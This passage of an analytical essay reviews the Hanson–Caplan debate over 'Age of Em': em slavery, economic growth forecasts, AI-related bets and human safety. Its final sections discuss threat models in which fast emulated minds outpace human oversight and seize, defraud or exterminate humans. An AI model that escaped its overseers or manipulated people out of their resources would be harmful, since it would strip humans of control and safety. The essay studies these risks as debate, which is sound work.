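This is a good answer to the claim that the most productive worker would be a drugged one with no stray thoughts. It is less fair to Alexander's values, since he had already accepted that people who love working long hours might be happy. He objected to workers who can't think about anything else, which clearly doesn't describe a psychiatrist who writes essays at night.

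Hanson's point about breaks is also weakened by his own forecasts. In a passage quoted in Alexander's review, he estimates that people lose about 0.1% of their mental performance per minute of work and recover 1% per minute of rest. At those rates, breaks take up roughly a tenth of the working day. But he uses the same figures to predict that many spurs will last about an hour. An employer can end a tired spur and start another from a rested copy, so one rest can serve thousands of workers. Most ems may therefore never take a break on the job, even if breaks are essential to human workers.

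Hanson's reply also doesn't address control of reward centres. An em could keep its friendships and its wandering mind while its employer decided when it felt pleasure. Hanson says he isn't offering long-term assurances and that it's reasonable to worry about what we will lose. He claims only that thoughtless workers wouldn't be the most productive in the early em era.

### Does competition find the efficient form?

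Hanson expects useful human habits to survive because they are efficient, while Alexander expects competition for efficiency to eliminate them. In a Washington Monthly article about Hanson's book, Henry Farrell, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts their shared assumption that competition quickly leads societies to the most efficient arrangements. Companies do come to resemble one another to some extent, but he thinks politics and people's preference for others like themselves explain this at least as much as competition does.

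If Farrell is right, Alexander can't assume that firms will remove people whenever it saves money, and Hanson can't assume that inefficiency will stop employers from making cruel changes to their workers' minds. Farrell points to Hannu Rajaniemi's science-fiction novels, in which the techniques used to make emulated minds are also used to reshape and break them, creating vast hierarchies of exploitation. He suspects that the future will be closer to Rajaniemi's kind of weirdness than to Hanson's.

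Hanson replies in *Henry Farrell on Age of Em* by comparing his forecasts to predicting climate, which is possible even when nobody can predict the weather months ahead. He asks whether Farrell really believes that societies are as likely to move away from efficient practices as towards them. His forecast is a single point with wide uncertainty around it, and he suspects that Farrell took him to be more confident than he was.

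A general tendency towards efficiency is enough to support many of Hanson's forecasts, such as low wages, but it is a weaker reason to expect that employers would treat ems well. Even if most employers found that a free mind works best, many might not, given the wide uncertainty. In an economy of trillions of ems, a small minority of bad employers could control a huge number of minds.

### Hanson's ratings

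At Econlib (2016), Caplan asked Hanson to rate three scenarios from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): "Earth as it currently exists", the em era as Hanson describes it, and the em era "if it ends in human extinction within one objective year".

Hanson answered in the comments, after repeating that his values shouldn't affect anyone's view of the book. He took the last question to mean that Caplan wanted a rating of the entire future, so he changed the first question to match. He gave 2 to a future in which humans carry on without ems or any other AI until they naturally die out, so the 2 is not his rating of life on Earth today. He gave 5 to reaching the em era with a decent chance of continuing beyond it, and 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later.

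Caplan wrote at Econlib that this was what he had "expected and feared". He was sure Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knows, and couldn't understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future. Caplan wasn't worried that robots would wipe out mankind, but he said that if they did, it would be worse than any disaster in history, and not even an infinite number of ems could make up for it.

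Hanson replied that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the total value of the future is huge, as he believes it is. He also mocked Caplan's view that ems wouldn't be conscious, calling it a "bizarrely numerological moral theory" to care only about minds made of atoms with a particular number of protons.

Hanson is right that a small fraction of an enormous total can be enormous, but this does not remove the comparison that troubles Caplan. On Hanson's scale, reaching the em era adds 3 points and losing all biological humans subtracts 0.1, one-thirtieth as much. He would therefore rather have ems without humans than humans without ems. Anyone who shares his view that ems matter morally can at least follow the reasoning, but someone who thinks ems feel nothing would value an em era without humans at close to zero.

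### Does the book take a side?

Hanson says these ratings have no bearing on the book, but Seth Baum found a similar preference in the text. In his review, *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017), he objects that the book favours creating ems without seriously considering whether doing so would be good. Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thinks the em era would probably go very badly for biological humans. He quotes a passage about subsidising the relevant technologies "to speed the arrival of this transition", and calls the book's position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous".

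In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that he tried not to take much of a position on the overall value of the em world. A section near the end of the book neutrally reviews several ways to evaluate it, and he was confident that many others would want to argue about the question. He complains that readers always look for such a position in a book like his and then say he hasn't defended it well enough.

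A book of forecasts can reasonably leave moral judgement to others. But a proposal to speed up the arrival of ems needs some reason to think their arrival would be good, and Hanson's reply doesn't address the passage about subsidies.

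## Bryan Caplan's case: docile slaves, slower growth and danger to humans

Caplan doesn't think ems would be conscious, so he thinks an em's life would be neither good nor bad. By his account, ems would feel no more pain than paper does in a shredder. He expects most of them to be slaves and calls this "a great outcome", in which humans would be rich and safe.

Caplan's first complaint about the book follows from this view. Hanson says he is leaving philosophy of mind aside, but Caplan thinks he only pretends to. Hanson invites readers to picture the lives of their "descendants", by which he means ems, but Caplan believes almost everyone else would take the word to mean biological humans. He says a truly agnostic author would have given biological humans about half the book, and he puts their actual share at about 2%.

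Hanson replied that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so giving them equal attention would have meant a very short book. Caplan found this bizarre because, on Hanson's own account, humans become fabulously wealthy and live lives of leisure almost overnight. Caplan wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to their politics and religion.

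Caplan is right that the book neglects a large subject. But most of Hanson's forecasts are about behaviour, and an em that behaves like the person scanned will take a job or join a clan whether or not it feels anything. Caplan's own argument about slavery relies on ems behaving this way without feelings, since he expects them to respond to threats of pain that he thinks they couldn't feel.

### The argument for slavery

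Hanson summarised Caplan as saying that all ems would be slaves with no human personality. Caplan corrected this to say that a large majority would be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

Caplan first argues that most people and their legal systems wouldn't see ems as human, because human empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another. He later added that people would treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like videogame characters. His evidence is *Twilight Zone* episodes in which attitudes change instantly once people learn that someone is a machine, though these mostly show how television writers expected people to react.

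At the start of the em era, humans would also decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. If neither law nor conscience stopped them, they would do whatever paid best, which could include enslaving the copies.

Caplan thinks the only selfish reason for owners not to rely on threats is that they don't know how much each worker can do. An owner who threatens to execute every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile has to kill 90% of them. If he can't tell a lazy slave from a weak one, he does better to offer some rewards as well. But the owner of an em could find out what it can do by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel and seeing what they achieve. Every later copy would have to match that or suffer horrible pain.

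Finally, Caplan argues that owners would choose docile minds because docile slaves are more profitable. Nobody has to spend resources on frightening them, which is why slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers". Only a tiny number of people would be scanned for copying, so he expects employers to pick humble workaholics with little personal life. He sees little danger of revolt from such workers. He also doesn't expect owners to become kinder, since kindness would cost more as the number of ems grew.

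### Would slaves do the work well?

Hanson thinks this gets the economics of work wrong. In *The Future of Slavery*, he reviews research on slavery and describes several ways to divide control over a person's actions, income and pain. Under "full control", the owner controls all three and often uses pain, as in silver mines and cotton fields. Slaves in complex jobs more often had "mixed control". They decided many details of their work, rarely suffered pain and kept some of their earnings, which a few used to buy their freedom. Under a "debt" arrangement, people choose their own job and home as long as they repay a loan. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so full control would be inefficient in all but a few parts of the economy. Investors could get their money back through debt without ruining ems' motivation.

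Caplan answers that research on motivation mostly studies free workers, who can quit if threatened with pain. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't leave, and Caplan says they "worked like dogs" and quickly gave him the bomb. When Hanson pointed out that Soviet and Nazi slaves weren't known for their productivity, Caplan replied that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

The Soviet example shows that frightened people can do difficult intellectual work, but not that fear makes them better at it. The United States had already built an atomic bomb with scientists who were free to resign, and Soviet spies had passed on details of its design.

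Hanson also doubts that employers would want docile minds. He found no data on docility among slaves, but personality researchers group docility with passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive in most jobs. He thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates with threats of pain. He accepts that ems might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than we are. But men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves.

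In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson adds that owners would value docility above everything else only if rebellions were frequent and costly. Slaves would then be worse value than free workers, either because they rebelled or because extreme docility made them less creative.

Hanson's point that slaves would cost no less than free workers on subsistence wages depends on how low wages fall. A commenter on Hanson's review calculated that if free ems earn 0.1% more than their running costs, an owner who spends 0.1% on monitoring gains nothing. But Hanson estimates that wages could be up to about four times running costs. At that level, a slave owner could save three-quarters of the wage, which would pay for a lot of monitoring.

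Hanson also objects to Caplan's view of how the em era would begin. He expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the first ems would come from high-earning volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he says that either these people expect decent treatment or somebody kills them against their will. This is a good reply to Caplan's claim that the law would ignore ems from the start, but it gives much less reason to think that later ems would be safe from slavery. Hanson admits that if slavery became legal and somebody enslaved even one productive em, its copies could fill a whole slave sector. Most of his case therefore depends on free workers being more productive than slaves.

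McCluskey raised a practical problem in a comment on Caplan's post. If a human owner checks once a day on an em that runs a thousand times faster than a human, about 2.7 years pass for the em between checks. McCluskey, who puts the gap at three or four years, compares such ems to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, a setting where slavery did not work well. Caplan's tests on a few dozen copies would help only if the job stayed much the same for years. Owners could appoint em overseers, but McCluskey expects em managers to empathise with their workers for the same reasons human managers do. Caplan could reply that owners would choose unsympathetic overseers, as he says plantation owners did. But someone would still have to supervise the overseers, and humans would be too slow to do it closely.

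Some of Hanson's history was wrong. He wrote that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, put the share at 25% in Tennessee and up to 57% in South Carolina. Hanson also said that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies, but in some interviews as many as 10% of former slaves reported a white father. Hansen knew of no historian who treats indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery. He also questioned Hanson's suggestion that poor credit markets might explain why owners didn't turn slaves into debtors, because well-developed credit markets helped people buy slaves.

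These corrections weaken Hanson's claim that slavery was usually a minority condition, because in at least one state most people were enslaved. They don't affect his other explanation for plantation slavery, that full control was especially productive there. That explanation fits his view that threats suit routine work, but it also shows that a modern market economy can keep millions of people enslaved when slavery is profitable.

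### The five-page audit

Caplan wrote that if employers copied robot-like people and treated them as slaves, "at least 90% of Robin's details are wrong". Hanson thought docility mattered much less and challenged him on Twitter to check five random pages of the book.

In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan limited the test to the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, three of the book's six parts. He used a random number generator to choose pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, then quoted passages from each and wrote a verdict under most of them. He agreed that firms could displace their rivals faster by copying whole teams, and that humans without assets or benefactors would probably starve. But he saw no reason for robot-like ems to form clans, since they would belong to their owners' teams. He also rejected the forecast that humans' share of wealth would shrink, because "Humans own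 ems, ems own nothing." Several passages got the verdict "Very vague, but ok." He lowered his overall estimate of how much Hanson gets wrong to 80%.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson redid Caplan's count of the book's errors. Of the 23 passages Caplan had quoted, Hanson set aside one that Caplan said he couldn't judge, one where they disagreed about the word "participate", and two that he thought Caplan had misread. Caplan had accepted seven of the remaining 19, so by Caplan's judgment Hanson was wrong on 12, or 63%. Six of those 12 disagreements came from Caplan's premise that ems are robot-like. Without that premise, Hanson puts the figure at 31%.

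Even if the four excluded passages count against Hanson, he is wrong in 16 of 23 cases, or 70%. But these figures only measure how often one economist agreed with another, and a forecast that is "very vague, but ok" isn't much of a success. The audit is more useful for showing how much depends on one premise. Hanson asked Caplan to name any highly productive workers who were robot-like in his sense and to cite some research, and complained that Caplan had yet to cite any.

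### How fast could an em economy grow?

Caplan's objection to Hanson's growth forecast doesn't depend on slavery. Hanson's working estimate is that the em economy would double every month, making it 4,096 times as large after a year. Today's economy doubles about every fifteen years, which is a little under 5% growth a year. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled that growth rate, and he calls monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim".

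One of Hanson's two arguments is that factories could copy themselves quickly. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in 33 days. Hanson infers that today's manufacturing technology could reproduce itself within a few weeks to a few months. Since factories would also make the workers, labour wouldn't run short.

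Hanson also argues from history. Growth sped up by a factor of more than fifty when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. A similar jump from today's rate would give a doubling time of between a week and a month. Cutting the doubling time from fifteen years to one month would make growth 180 times faster. This is "only a weak clue", as Hanson admits, because it rests on only two earlier jumps.

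Caplan replies that hundreds of bottlenecks would get in the way. Zoning laws alone might be enough, and natural resources and good locations could run short. If ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual slow pace. Hanson answers that people could have used the same argument to rule out the earlier jumps. He accepts that regulation might delay the em economy, but says a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan says such a place would have to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He gives ems a 1% chance of appearing within a century. If they do, he thinks one in a million is a generous estimate of the chance that they will lead to monthly doubling.

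The printer calculation leaves out the work of mining and refining metal and building power stations. If one essential input takes a year to double and nothing can replace it, the economy can't keep doubling every month. Fast-thinking ems might find substitutes, but thinking faster doesn't speed up physical processes such as concrete setting. This is a good reason to doubt Hanson's figure of a month, but it hardly justifies odds of a million to one, or Caplan's claim that the economy will "never" double even in a year. In a comment on Caplan's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year. The post lists political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks but doesn't identify a specific one.

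Caplan has since changed his mind about what AI can do. In *AI Bet!*, he wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and he bet that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. ChatGPT had just earned a D on his labour economics midterm. Three months later GPT-4 got an A, and in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* he admitted his "surprise and no small dismay".

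Caplan remained sceptical about growth. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he predicts that AI will take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did. He will pay Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 if world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, by the end of 2044. Otherwise he wins $1,000. Output would have to grow by about 7% a year to quadruple in twenty years. Caplan can expect to profit from the bet only if he thinks the combined chance of the two outcomes is below one in six.

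Many economists still agree with Caplan that growth will be much slower than technologists expect. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are exploding but think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and consider 4–5% more reasonable for advanced economies. They are arguing with AI insiders such as Anthropic's Sholto Douglas, who advises people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. Moll has bet $40,000 that US output per person won't grow by 15% in any one year by the end of 2033. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the odds as four to one, which implies a 20% chance of such growth.

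History offers some support for this caution. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), lists the inventions of the past 150 years, from electric light to the internet. Average US income per person grew at about 2% a year throughout that period. Hanson could answer that none of those inventions let factories make workers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts now disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Hanson and Caplan had the same kind of disagreement in 2016, when Caplan granted the technology but disputed Hanson's growth forecast.

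### Would biological humans be safe?

Caplan also doubts Hanson's hope that ems would treat humans like retirees, because ems experience millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, he calculates, the chance over a human year is around 40%.

If each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of a seizure, the probability of at least one in *n* generations is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 40% after 100 generations. At a thousand times human speed, a calendar year contains 40 generations of 25 years each, so the risk is about 18% in one year and 33% in two. To fit 100 generations into one calendar year, each would have to last only ten subjective years. Caplan made up the 0.5%, and he assumes that the risk never falls as ems and humans get used to sharing the same laws. Still, a risk that looks tiny to each generation of ems could be frightening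 to the humans living alongside them.

Hanson replied that Caplan had misread "a reasonable hope" as a promise of safety. Caplan told him to forget about guarantees and say whether the argument was wrong, and if so, why.

Caplan and Hanson debated at the Soho Forum in New York on 17 October 2016, on whether robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages. Caplan later reported that Hanson had admitted a 30% chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant "at most, not at least", and wasn't sure what he had actually said. Even as an upper limit, 30% is high. Spread over 40 generations, it comes to about 0.9% per generation, nearly twice the figure Caplan had used.

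Caplan isn't worried, because he expects ems to be docile. He thinks human-like ems would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met. Within a few em generations, they would develop a separate identity and vastly outnumber a class of rich humans who contributed nothing. Robot-like ems would leave humans in charge, much as shareholders are in charge of a company whose daily work they never see. So Caplan thinks that if Hanson is right about em psychology, the future Hanson describes is far more dangerous than Hanson admits. But Caplan's optimism depends on owners keeping control of ems who experience almost three years between daily checks.

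Humans could also lose their wealth without violence. Baum thinks that ems so much smarter than humans, and so keen on profit, would surely find ways to "trick, threaten, or otherwise entice" them out of it. Humans would then probably die out or scrape by on whatever the ems left them. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that less intelligent people have usually kept their wealth throughout history, and that wealth and intelligence are only weakly correlated today. Retirees also control much wealth, though they are less powerful than younger people in most ways.

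These examples show that clever people don't automatically take everything. But today's retirees live at the same speed as anyone who might cheat them, and they can hire equally clever people to protect them. Humans in the em era could hire ems too, but would have trouble telling whether those advisers were honest. A fraud could run for years of em time while its victim slept for one night. Hanson thinks humans should probably worry more about what comes after the em era.
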